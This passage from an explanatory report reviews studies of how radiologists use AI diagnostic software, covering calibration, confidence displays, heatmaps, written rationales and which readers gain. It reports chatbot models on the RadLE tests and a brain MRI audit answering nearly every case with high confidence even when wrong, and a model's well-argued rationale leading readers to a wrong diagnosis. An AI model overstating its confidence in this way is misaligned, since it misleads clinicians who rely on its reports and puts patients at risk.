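Trust in the system may also differ between the studies. Dratsch's readers saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to rely on the system, and the radiologists in the embolism study had years to get used to theirs. But Agarwal and colleagues estimated weights from people who had only just started using CheXpert. Radiologists might give a familiar system more weight, and so overrule it less and yield to it more.

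The eye tracking suggests that the software can also affect how thoroughly radiologists search. No choice of weights can represent this, because the weighted formula treats the radiologist's own evidence as fixed, which is also why underweighting appeared safe. A radiologist who searches a mammogram less thoroughly because the software has marked nothing may never see the cancer, and so have less evidence than they would have had unaided, however little weight they give the software. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists spent slightly longer on each case with the software, so there is no sign that they cut their search short, although time is only a rough guide to where they looked.

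## Does it help to show how sure the system is, or why?

A yes/no flag looks the same whether the software is nearly certain or close to undecided. Suppose the software at the hospital with 1,000 chest X-rays flagged every patient with a score of 0.7 or more. It would flag 150 patients, of whom 80, or 53%, have pneumonia. The corrected probabilities would separate them into 50 patients with an 80% chance of pneumonia and 100 with a 40% chance. A radiologist who knows which group a patient belongs to can better judge when to overrule the software.

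Seeing how confident the system is doesn't always help real radiologists. Their accuracy fell when CheXpert's scores were middling. The benefit depends largely on whether the score is accurate and whether seeing it changes what they do.

### Is the stated confidence accurate?

Several recent tests cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind consumer chatbots, rather than the devices that regulators have cleared for hospitals. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) introduced one such test, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, as a set of deliberately difficult cases chosen to separate novices from experts. On the 50 cases of the first version, expert radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% through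 its web interface and averaged 57% over three further runs.

The second version, RadLE 2.0, also scores confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 cases. For each case, a model gave a diagnosis and rated its confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". A high-confidence diagnosis earned full points if it was correct and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

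The strongest models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so part of the gap in scores must come from how they used their confidence. For example, a hypothetical model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 110 right. It gains 10 points for each right answer and loses 10 for each wrong one, for a total of 200. If it had answered "I don't know" in 50 of the 90 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 700 with no more correct diagnoses. The research team says that several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) and models with medical training attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

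A good RadLE score doesn't require full calibration, though. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong answer loses at every confidence level, a model with a probability *p* of being right has an expected gain of (2*p* − 1) times the points at stake. It scores best on average by reporting full confidence whenever *p* is above 50% and declining otherwise. A model could do this perfectly without being able to tell a 60% chance from a 95% chance, a difference that matters a great deal to a radiologist deciding whether to overrule it.

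*Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an audit of AI models on brain MRI, also found that models almost never declined to answer. All of them were close to chance at telling left from right (laterality). The most accurate model was no safer than the others in how it expressed confidence. Medical training did not reliably help either. The general models distinguished brain images from other images with balanced accuracies (the average accuracy across the categories) of 0.91 to 0.99, but MedGemma, a medically trained version of one of them, reached only 0.66.

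Specialised radiology software may do better than this. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, no general-purpose model passed any of 70 mock exam sheets for trainee radiologists, and neither did MedGemma. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. The probabilities from CheXpert, a specialised system, still seem to have been too high.

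Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes a report and rates its confidence in it. Training reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual quality, from 0.310 to 0.034, and the reports stayed about as good. The model's confidence in individual sentences remained harder to calibrate. This matters because a report may be right about the heart and wrong about a small nodule, and one rating for the whole report doesn't show the radiologist which sentence to check.

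### What happened when radiologists saw the certainty

In one small experiment, radiologists became more accurate when they saw the software's prediction, its certainty and a heatmap together. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, asked four radiologists to classify 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. All the lesions were graded BI-RADS 4, which means suspicious enough for a biopsy, and the radiologists' answers were checked against the biopsy results. The radiologists saw cropped images without clinical history.

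They read every image twice without the software, six weeks apart. Immediately after the second reading, they saw the software's output in stages and could change their answer at each stage. The heatmap colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the prediction. The stated certainty is the software's probability for the class it predicted, so a lesion with a 20% probability of malignancy appears as benign with 80% certainty.

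| What the radiologists saw | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Image and heatmap | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Image, heatmap, prediction and certainty | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The software alone had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 70%, which gives an accuracy of 73%. The assisted radiologists therefore did better than both the software and their own unaided readings. This is complementarity, though on a narrow task.

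The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the certainty, because the radiologists always saw it with the heatmap and the prediction. Jungmann and colleagues conclude that the heatmap alone didn't help, but the accuracy in the middle row of the table is lower than both the sensitivity and the specificity. This is impossible, because accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by the number of malignant and benign lesions. With 99 malignant and 101 benign lesions, it should be about 76.5%. If that is the correct figure, the heatmap accounts for about half of the total gain. But 55% of the changes radiologists made after seeing only the heatmap were wrong, which suggests it didn't help at all.

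Some answers might also have changed because the radiologists looked at the image again. On average, each radiologist made 21 changes in response to the software, and 64% of them were correct. But even without the software, each radiologist's answers differed between two readings for roughly 40 to 70 of the 200 lesions, an estimate based on their agreement with themselves (a kappa of 0.31 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study had no comparison group that looked again without the software.

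All four radiologists said the prediction and the certainty both affected how much they trusted the software. They reported changing their minds when its certainty reached 70–80% and the heatmap looked plausible.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a larger study, by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, of language models that suggest a diagnosis and write a rationale for it. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases. In one arrangement, GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while in the other, the older GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27%.

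Readers were more likely to use a suggestion well (presumably by accepting it if right and rejecting it if wrong) when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). The odds ratio for reader expertise was 2.06. The link with confidence could arise even if no reader saw the number. Confident suggestions are usually right more often, so a reader who accepts most suggestions will handle the confident ones better. AuntMinnie doesn't report whether the readers saw the model's confidence. To measure the effect of showing it, researchers have to show it to some people and hide it from others.

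### Showing it to some people and not to others

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge whether each of 15 skin lesions was cancer. Most were young and well educated. After judging each lesion, they saw the software's suggestion and gave a final answer. The software was right about 12 of the lesions.

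Cao and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The first showed no confidence, the second showed the software's original percentage, and the third showed a percentage corrected for calibration. The fourth showed the corrected figure as a frequency. For a confidence of 72%, it showed that the software would classify 72 of 100 similar lesions as benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

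| Display | Were people likelier to switch when the software was more confident? | Wrong suggestions followed after an initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Original percentage | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Corrected percentage | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Corrected frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

People who saw a percentage were no more likely to adopt a high-confidence suggestion than a low-confidence one. Correcting the percentage did not change this, but the correction was modest, lowering the average from 88% to 80%. A larger correction, like the one CheXpert's probabilities seem to need, might have more effect.

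The frequency display changed behaviour, but perhaps not because people understand frequencies better than percentages. Its last number is the confidence multiplied by itself, so 72% becomes 51 and 95% becomes 90. Anyone who compared that number with 100 would have seen a much wider gap between low-confidence and high-confidence suggestions than the percentages show. The result is also uncertain because only about a dozen people saw each display.

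No display protected people from wrong suggestions, and the differences in the last column are well within chance. One reason the displays failed is that the software was sometimes wrong with high confidence. It called one cancer benign with an original confidence of 94%, although 86% of the participants had recognised it as cancer. A display that persuades people to follow confident suggestions will persuade some of them to follow this one. Overall, accuracy rose from 53% unaided to 67% with the software, but the software alone was 80% accurate.

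Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, studied a task further from medicine, but they measured results for each combination of human and software confidence, which the radiology studies did not. They gave 112 online workers eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and asked them to guess whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. Each worker saw four examples of each confidence combination.

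Each worker saw one of four displays. The first showed only the model's prediction. The second added its confidence. The third also showed how reliable the model was for each of the two answers, and the fourth added an explanation of which facts had mattered most.

| Worker | Model | Change in the worker's accuracy after seeing the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Sure | Significant gain with every display except the third |
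| Unsure | Unsure | Significant gain only with the third display |
| Sure | Unsure | Almost none |
| Sure | Sure | Usually a slight loss, significant only with explanations |

Workers gained when only the model was sure, as we would hope, but so did workers who saw only its prediction and couldn't tell how confident it was. This gain doesn't require displaying the confidence, because a confident model is usually right more often and people who are unsure take advice more readily.

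Regression to the mean is much less of a problem in this experiment than in the chest X-ray study's breakdown by radiologists' own confidence. Papantonis and Belle chose easy and hard examples in advance and checked them with 15 other people, rather than sorting the answers by the first judgement of the same workers whose improvement they were measuring.

The workers didn't lose accuracy when they and the model were both unsure, but this is only weak evidence that radiologists wouldn't. Half of the people in the salary examples earned more than $100,000, so a model probability near 50% was close to the base rate and gave the workers little reason to change their minds. By contrast, a score of 30% for a rare disease can lead a radiologist to count the same evidence twice. An experiment would need to include a rare finding to test for this error.

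### Can an explanation reveal shared evidence?

An explanation could in principle correct this error. For the patient whom the radiologist and the software both put at 30%, a heatmap might show that the software had responded to the hazy patch the radiologist had already seen. The radiologist would then have a reason to stay at 30%. If the heatmap instead highlighted a faint pattern elsewhere that the radiologist had missed, the software's evidence would be at least partly new, and the estimate should probably rise, perhaps as far as 62%.

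Radiologists may draw the opposite conclusion. Those in the BI-RADS 4 study were ready to change their minds when the heatmap looked plausible, and half of them used it to compare the regions it highlighted with their own findings. A heatmap looks most plausible when it covers what the radiologist already thought important, which is also when the software is most likely to be using evidence the radiologist has already considered. A match is a good sign that the software hasn't responded to something irrelevant, such as a label on the film, but it doesn't show that the software has added any new information.

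The heatmaps were also hard to interpret. Jungmann and colleagues report that the heatmaps mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, whereas the radiologists looked for features such as asymmetry and distorted tissue. A heatmap shows which pixels affected the prediction, but not why.

The best result for heatmaps comes from the mammography simulation in Milan, where the six radiologists often followed wrong advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers changed 30% of the software's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. They showed half of the changed recommendations before the radiologist had made a decision and half afterwards.

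| When the altered recommendation appeared | Followed without a heatmap | Followed with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

For the least experienced readers, the rate in the first row fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. On the mammograms with unaltered recommendations, accuracy was 86.2% without the software and 90.1% with the software and the heatmap.

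The halving probably overstates what heatmaps would do in practice. All the radiologists read the mammograms unaided first, then with the software, and finally with the heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. By the third round, they had more practice and more experience of the software's mistakes. The researchers' adjusted odds ratio for advice shown before the decision, 0.56, corresponds to a fall from 36% to only about 24%.

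How the researchers created the errors may matter even more. AuntMinnieEurope reports that they altered the recommendations but mentions no change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps came from the original software, some would have contradicted the altered recommendations. A radiologist might see a higher category next to a heatmap with nothing suspicious under it, and rightly reject the advice. When real software makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may look consistent with the wrong answer. A test with the software's own errors, like the one Taib and colleagues ran with Lunit, would show whether heatmaps still help.

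### When a good explanation supports a wrong answer

Written rationales can persuade readers whether or not the diagnosis is right. In Song's study, the language model suggested that a woman's chest wall mass was a synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, when it was actually a solitary fibrous tumour. The researchers had rated the model's rationale 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection and gave an excellent rationale. All five readers reached the right diagnosis, though three had been wrong at first.

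Across all the cases, a better rationale made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers would otherwise reject 40% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones, then with the better rationale they would reject about 35% of the correct ones and accept about 53% of the wrong ones.

If the model is right in 76 of 100 cases, as GPT-5 was, a better rationale leads readers to accept about four more correct suggestions and three more wrong ones. If it is right in only 27, as GPT-4o was, they accept one or two more correct suggestions and about ten more wrong ones. These figures depend on invented starting rates, under which better rationales do more good than harm only if the model is right at least 71% of the time. More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds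 ratio 0.54), but they can't always recognise a well-argued mistake.

In the salary experiment, explanations helped workers understand the model but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. The workers who received explanations were also the only group whose accuracy fell significantly when the worker and the model were both sure. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the explanations made these workers rely on the model slightly too much. Cao and colleagues also cite several earlier experiments in which explanations increased people's reliance on wrong advice.

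Heatmaps seem to have reduced reliance on wrong advice in Milan, while rationales increased it in Seoul. This may be because a radiologist can compare a heatmap with the image in seconds, whereas a fluent rationale gives reasons to believe the diagnosis and may omit reasons against it. The errors also differed, since researchers planted them in the Milan study and language models produced them in the Seoul study. Neither study tested both kinds of explanation on the same errors.

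### Telling the radiologist to ignore an unsure system

If middling scores do more harm than good, the software could stop showing them. At the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented a mammography display that sorts cases into three zones. The "rule-in" zone contains positive predictions that radiologists can rely on, and the "rule-out" zone contains reliable negative ones. For cases in the third, uncertain zone, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

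Hall (2026) reports these results in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* The negative predictive value is the share without cancer among the women the reader cleared.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard software | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three-zone display | 95% | 94.6% |

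There was no significant difference in specificity, in AUC or in the share of positive readings that were correct.

Hall's summary gives the display's sensitivity as 93%, but the text gives 95%, which fits the other figures better. At a sensitivity of 93%, the reported negative predictive value would require a specificity about 1.6 times that of the unaided readers, and the researchers would probably have found a difference that large significant. At 95%, the specificity would need to be only about 1.2 times the unaided readers'.

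Hall doesn't give the number of readers or mammograms, but the study was probably small. The three sensitivities correspond to 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, which would fit three radiologists who each read 20 cancers, for example. Cancer must also have been very common in the sample, because a third of the women the unaided readers cleared had it. In ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, the negative predictive value is already high without software and can't rise much. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says that the display needs to be tested in larger reader studies and more diverse screening populations.

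It is also unclear why sensitivity rose so much. Advice to ignore the software can stop a radiologist from following a bad suggestion, but it can't help them find a cancer they have missed. Most of the gain over unaided reading therefore probably came from the other two zones, where radiologists may have followed the software more readily because the display described its prediction as reliable. If so, they might also be more likely to follow a wrong prediction that is described as reliable. Hall doesn't report results for such cases.

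Whether to withhold a middling score depends on how much new evidence it contains. The table uses the earlier example of the hospital with a 10% base rate, in a case where the radiologist and the software each put a patient's chance of disease at 30%. As before, a miss counts as 2 units of harm and an unnecessary follow-up as 1. With the weights estimated from the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologist orders follow-up only if the score is shown.

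| What the software's score contributes | Correct probability | Harm per 100 patients if the score is shown | Harm per 100 patients if it is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the finding, once the radiologist has seen the image | 18% | 82 | 36 |
| Nothing new | 30% | 70 | 60 |
| Independent evidence | 62% | 38 | 124 |

Withholding the score reduces the loss by 10 units when the score only repeats what the radiologist knows, but increases it by 86 when the score adds independent evidence. If these were the only two possibilities, the hospital should withhold such scores only if at least 90% of them added nothing. For CheXpert, the losses at middling scores are a reason to withhold those scores. The opposite could be true for a system that detects more of what radiologists miss.

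An "uncertain" label is informative even without a number. Suppose the software at this hospital shows the label in place of every score between 20% and 60%, and that 30% of the patients who receive it have pneumonia. For a radiologist who knows this, the label is as informative as a score of 30%, and the radiologist can count shared evidence twice just as easily. The display would then prevent double counting only if radiologists followed its instruction to ignore the software. They might find that easier if the display didn't show which cases were uncertain, but then they couldn't tell an uncertain case from one the software hadn't analysed.

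## Do radiologists know when they are right, and does that decide who gains?

Telling radiologists to rely on their own judgement when the software reports low confidence works only if that judgement is sound in those cases. Radiologists who can recognise their own weak readings can defer to the software on those and overrule it on the rest. Without that ability, a radiologist has no good way to choose between the two answers, however clearly the software shows its confidence.

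### Two kinds of self-knowledge

An article on how physicians judge their own performance, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, distinguishes calibration from resolution. A physician who expects 10% of their initial diagnoses to be wrong is well calibrated if 10% of them are. Resolution is the ability to tell one's right answers from the wrong ones, and so to be more confident in the right ones.

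In this invented example, three radiologists read the same 100 X-rays and answer yes or no. Each is right on 48 of the 50 clear cases and 32 of the 50 difficult ones, or 80 in total. The software is right on 38 of the 50 cases in each group, or 76 in total. All three radiologists know that the software is right 76% of the time, and when they disagree with it, they choose the answer they think is more likely to be right.

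| Radiologist | Confidence on clear cases | Confidence on difficult cases | Gives way to the software | Correct with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | Never | 80 |
| B | 96% | 64% | On the difficult cases | 86 |
| C | 99% | 91% | Never | 80 |

Only B gains from the software, and together they do better than either alone. A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because A feels equally sure about every case. C knows which cases are harder but is so overconfident that C trusts their own answer over the software's even on those. To gain from this software, a radiologist needs both calibration and resolution.

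### Confident on the hardest X-rays

*80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by researchers at the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. The researchers asked 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, to judge whether each of 48 X-rays showed a bone tumour or normal bone. On the hardest cases, the participants were right only about 37% of the time, but their confidence was still about 80%.

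The participants did worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers, which suggests that many of these X-rays were misleading and not just faint. A harmless shadow that looks like a tumour gives a reader a reason to feel sure, so the rule "give way when you are unsure" fails. Someone who is 80% confident will also overrule software that they believe is right 75% of the time, even though the software may be a much better guide.

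The figures combine radiologists with clinicians from other specialties, so they don't show how overconfident the radiologists were. If the researchers ranked the X-rays' difficulty by how many participants got them wrong, accuracy on the hardest ones would be low partly because of how they were chosen, but that wouldn't explain why confidence stayed so high.

*Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review of the psychological and medical literature for radiology training, found only a weak correlation between physicians' views of their own abilities and outside assessments of those abilities. Overconfidence was more common than underconfidence, particularly among the less competent. The radiologists who make the most mistakes may therefore also be the least willing to accept corrections from an AI system.

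Radiologists could learn how well calibrated they are from their own reports, but Amini observes in *Confidence Calibration* that they rarely check their forecasts. At MD Anderson Cancer Center, nine radiologists agreed on three ranges for the probability that a soft tissue sarcoma had returned after surgery: up to 15%, 15–85% and above 85%. With standard ranges, a hospital can count how often the cancer had returned for each range. But the middle range is so wide that a radiologist who uses it will nearly always appear calibrated, so the check is informative mainly for the two outer ranges.

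### Assistance makes readers more confident

Radiologists' confidence also changes when they see the software's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging. Each resident read mammograms of 223 breasts, for a total of 2,230 readings. For each breast, they chose a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with their first answers and the software's marks and level of suspicion.

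The residents changed the category in 9.7% of readings. They changed it in 23.3% of readings where their confidence had been 1 and 27.0% where it had been 2, but only 3.6% where it had been 5. They changed it far more often when they were unsure, as the weights from the chest X-ray experiment would predict. Some of these changes would happen without the software, because a reader who hesitated between two categories may well choose the other one next time.

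Confidence changed about twice as often as the category did, with 372 increases and 57 decreases. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Exact agreement with two expert breast radiologists went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Agreement improved more for the most important cases, the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for category 4 or 5. The share of these that the residents also placed in category 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The published percentages imply that there were only about 30 such breasts, so the increase is equivalent to all ten residents changing their minds about three of them.

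In 325 readings, residents changed their confidence but not the category. In 83.4% of these, they said they did so because they trusted the software over their initial judgement. Most were probably reassured because it agreed with them. But the software analysed the ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, which the residents had already examined along with three-dimensional images. Its agreement was therefore weaker confirmation than an independent opinion would have been, and readers who don't account for this overlap will become more confident than they should be, even when their diagnosis stays the same.

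Added confidence does the most harm when the answer is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with dental X-rays. Six final-year students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists looked for early tooth decay on 369 surfaces between teeth. They graded each surface from sound to deep decay and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. They worked first without software and then, at least four weeks later, with software that marked suspected decay. Three other dental radiologists had agreed on the correct grades.

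Without the software, every group was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so the readers had some resolution. With the software, confidence rose in both right and wrong answers. The gap in confidence between the two narrowed for the students and general dentists, so their confidence became less useful for telling which answers to doubt. The dental radiologists' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than the other groups' did.

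The software's errors help explain why dentists felt surer of wrong answers. It almost never marked a sound surface, but it found only 55% of the decayed ones. About 24% of the surfaces it left unmarked were decayed, compared with 41% of all surfaces, so a missing mark was some evidence that a surface was sound but far from proof. The general dentists were more confident with the software, but they found only 64% of the decayed surfaces with it, compared with 72% unaided.

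Neither study can show how much of the added confidence came from the software, because both put the assisted reading second and had no group that read twice without software. Readers may have felt surer simply because they had seen the images before, and the residents could also see their own first answers. The narrower gap in the dental study could be partly due to the scale, because confidence in right answers started closer to the maximum of 4 and had less room to rise.

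### Experience and skill are poor predictors

In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with the software. We would expect about half to improve by chance if the software had no effect on anyone, so this figure doesn't show that the software helps some radiologists and hurts others.

Yu and colleagues looked for real differences in how much 140 of those radiologists gained from the AI. They measured the gain as the reduction in the distance between the radiologist's probability and the expert panel's average, across the 15 findings for which CheXpert gave an output. To allow for chance, they moved each radiologist's estimated gain towards the group average, and moved less certain estimates further. After this adjustment, the estimates still ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. For comparison, the radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from 6 to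 14 points.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools didn't predict who would gain. Yu and colleagues used a model combining all three to divide the radiologists into a group predicted to gain more and a group predicted to gain less. The first group gained 0.07 points on average and the second 0.09. A perfect predictor would have produced one group with an average gain of 0.47 points and another with an average loss of 0.36.

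Unaided skill was also a poor predictor of who gained, once Yu and colleagues had allowed for regression to the mean. If a researcher uses the same readings to measure skill and to calculate the gain, radiologists who happened to read badly without the software will seem to benefit from it. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measures, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.3 points to the gain, a highly significant result. The relationship was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, which suggests that much of the apparent advantage for weaker radiologists was an artefact.

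The software's accuracy on each case mattered more. When CheXpert's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, assistance reduced the radiologists' errors by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, assistance increased them by 16.8 points, though only 371 readings fell into that group. A radiologist who could recognise such failures would avoid large losses in accuracy, but years of experience evidently do not guarantee that ability.

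### Does calibration predict who gains?

Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* tests whether calibration, as well as skill, affects who gains from AI. The idea comes from an earlier experiment by Caplin, Martin and colleagues, in which online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, sometimes with AI help. Participants gave a probability, which the researchers used to determine both their yes/no answer and their confidence in it. Those who were less accurate unaided gained more from the AI. Among participants of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. The researchers measured accuracy and calibration on one set of images and the gains on another, which protects the comparison from the kind of regression to the mean that Yu and colleagues demonstrated.

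For the chest X-rays, Martin uses all 227 radiologists and the same 15 findings as Yu and colleagues. Accuracy again means being on the same side of 50% as the panel. Confidence is the probability that the radiologist gives to the chosen answer, so a radiologist who puts a finding at 30% is 70% confident that it is absent. The calibration score depends on the gap between average confidence and accuracy:

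calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

The best possible score is zero. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time scores −5 points.

To limit regression to the mean, Martin measures both traits on all of the radiologist's unaided cases except the one used to calculate the gain. The table shows how the gain changes, in percentage points, for a radiologist one standard deviation higher on a trait.

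| Traits in the model | Change in gain with higher accuracy | Change in gain with better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | – |
| Calibration only | – | −0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.026) |

Well-calibrated radiologists did not, as a group, gain more from the AI than others did. Calibration predicts the gain only among radiologists of similar accuracy. This is because accurate radiologists tend to be well calibrated but also have fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, which cancels any advantage their calibration brings. The three models together imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration.

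In the model with both traits, inaccurate but well-calibrated radiologists should gain most. Someone one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, compared with an average of 0.5. Someone with the opposite combination would lose about 0.7 points. But few radiologists fit either description, because accuracy and calibration have a correlation of 0.7.

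The differences are also small in practice. A gain of 0.49 percentage points across 15 findings is about one more correct judgement for every 14 patients. A hospital could not use these scores to predict reliably which of its radiologists would benefit.

### What the calibration score can't show

Radiologists A and B in the invented example would both get a perfect calibration score, because each has an average confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time. But only B gains from the software. The score compares average confidence with average accuracy, so it doesn't measure whether a radiologist is more confident when right than when wrong. A positive result for calibration is therefore not direct evidence that radiologists gain because they know which of their readings to doubt.

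A simpler explanation is that less confident radiologists give the software more weight. If two overconfident radiologists are equally accurate, the one with the better calibration score is by definition less confident. That radiologist may follow the software more often on every kind of case, and gain because CheXpert was more accurate than most of the participants. When Martin replaces the calibration score with confidence minus accuracy, the estimated gain is 0.34 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in that difference. This is consistent with the explanation but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12).

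Confidence may also be a proxy for skill. In the largest part of the experiment, each radiologist read only 30 patients' cases without the software, so two radiologists with the same measured accuracy may not be equally good. If better radiologists tend to be more confident, the less confident of the two is probably weaker and has more to gain from the software. A calibration score that rewards lower confidence would then partly reflect lower skill.

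The result also varies between the three designs. The association with calibration was strongest in Design 3, at +0.81 points, but the assisted reading in that design was always a second look, and well-calibrated readers might be better at correcting themselves. In Design 2, where the order varied, the estimate was +0.15 and not significant. Both designs were small, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

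The result also depends on other choices in the analysis. With a standard measure of calibration error, which compares stated probabilities with actual frequencies in ten ranges, the association was +0.36 and not significant. When other participants supplied the correct answers instead of the expert panel, the association was stronger than in the main analysis (+0.67, p = 0.001). Martin did not register the analysis in advance, so the result is best treated as a promising hypothesis to be tested on new radiologists.

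### Do weaker radiologists gain more?

Yu and colleagues concluded that unaided skill doesn't reliably predict the gain, while Martin finds that it does once calibration is included in the model. The results are closer than these conclusions suggest, because both studies' estimates point towards larger gains for weaker radiologists, and Martin's association isn't significant at the 5% level either when calibration is left out.

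Sample size accounts for part of the difference. When Martin repeats the analysis on a list of 140 radiologists that came with the earlier study's code, the association with accuracy weakens from −0.69 to −0.43 and is no longer significant, even with calibration included. The association with calibration isn't significant either. Both estimates are compatible with the results for all 227 radiologists, but a sample of 140 is too small to distinguish them from zero.

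The studies also define skill and improvement differently. Suppose the panel's average probability for a finding is 90%, and a radiologist moves from 60% to 85% after seeing the AI's output. Yu and colleagues would record an improvement of 25 points. Martin would record none, because both of the radiologist's estimates are above 50%. If the radiologist moved from 45% to 55% instead, Yu and colleagues would record an improvement of 10 points, and Martin would record a wrong answer corrected.

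Both methods remove the direct overlap between the readings that measure skill and those that measure the gain. But a radiologist who was tired or careless throughout the unaided readings would still look weak on every case, and would then seem to improve when the assisted readings went normally. Leaving out one case at a time can't correct for a problem that affects every case. The risk is greatest in Design 3, where the unaided readings always came first.

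The dental study avoids this problem because Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues grouped readers by profession rather than by performance. The table shows each group's agreement with the correct grades, measured by a kappa that counts large errors more heavily. The software's kappa was 0.67.

| Group | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Dental students | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| General dentists | 0.71 | 0.71 |
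| Dental radiologists | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The students started below the software and rose almost to its level, while the radiologists started above it and may have got worse, although their change wasn't statistically significant. We would expect this if all the readers moved towards the software regardless of how good it was. Weaker readers would gain because the software was better than they were, even if they couldn't tell which of its answers to trust.

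Skill can also make radiologists better at rejecting bad advice, as it seems to have done in the Seoul study that AuntMinnie describes. But less skilled radiologists have more mistakes for the software to correct. Which group gains more will depend on how good the software is, so a result for CheXpert may not hold for a better or worse system.

### Would better calibration lead to larger gains?

Even if calibrated radiologists gain more than others of similar accuracy, teaching calibration might not help. Martin cautions that the results are associations and don't show what would happen if someone changed a radiologist's calibration. The calibrated radiologists may have been more careful or more used to thinking in probabilities, and either trait could have helped them use the software. Some may have just been better at expressing their judgements on the experiment's slider.

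The effect of the teaching would also depend on what it changed. Radiologist C, who is right 80% of the time but 95% confident, could learn to lower every estimate by 15 points. C's confidence on the difficult cases would then be 76%, the same as the software's accuracy, so C would have no clear reason to defer to the software, even though it is right more often than C on those cases. C might gain nothing despite a perfect calibration score. To gain as much as B, C would have to learn to lower their confidence much more on the difficult cases than on the clear ones.

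## What training would correct these errors?

Teaching radiologists to be less confident on difficult cases would correct only one of their errors. They would also have to learn how much the AI's score adds to a judgement they have already made, and when to defer to the AI if they disagree with it. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment received a fair amount of instruction and still misjudged both.

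### Instruction without feedback

Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants written instructions and a video that explained how CheXpert was built, gave its accuracy for various diseases and compared it with radiologists. Participants then saw fifty example X-rays with CheXpert's probabilities, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. They still showed dependence neglect and, on the main estimates, underweighting.

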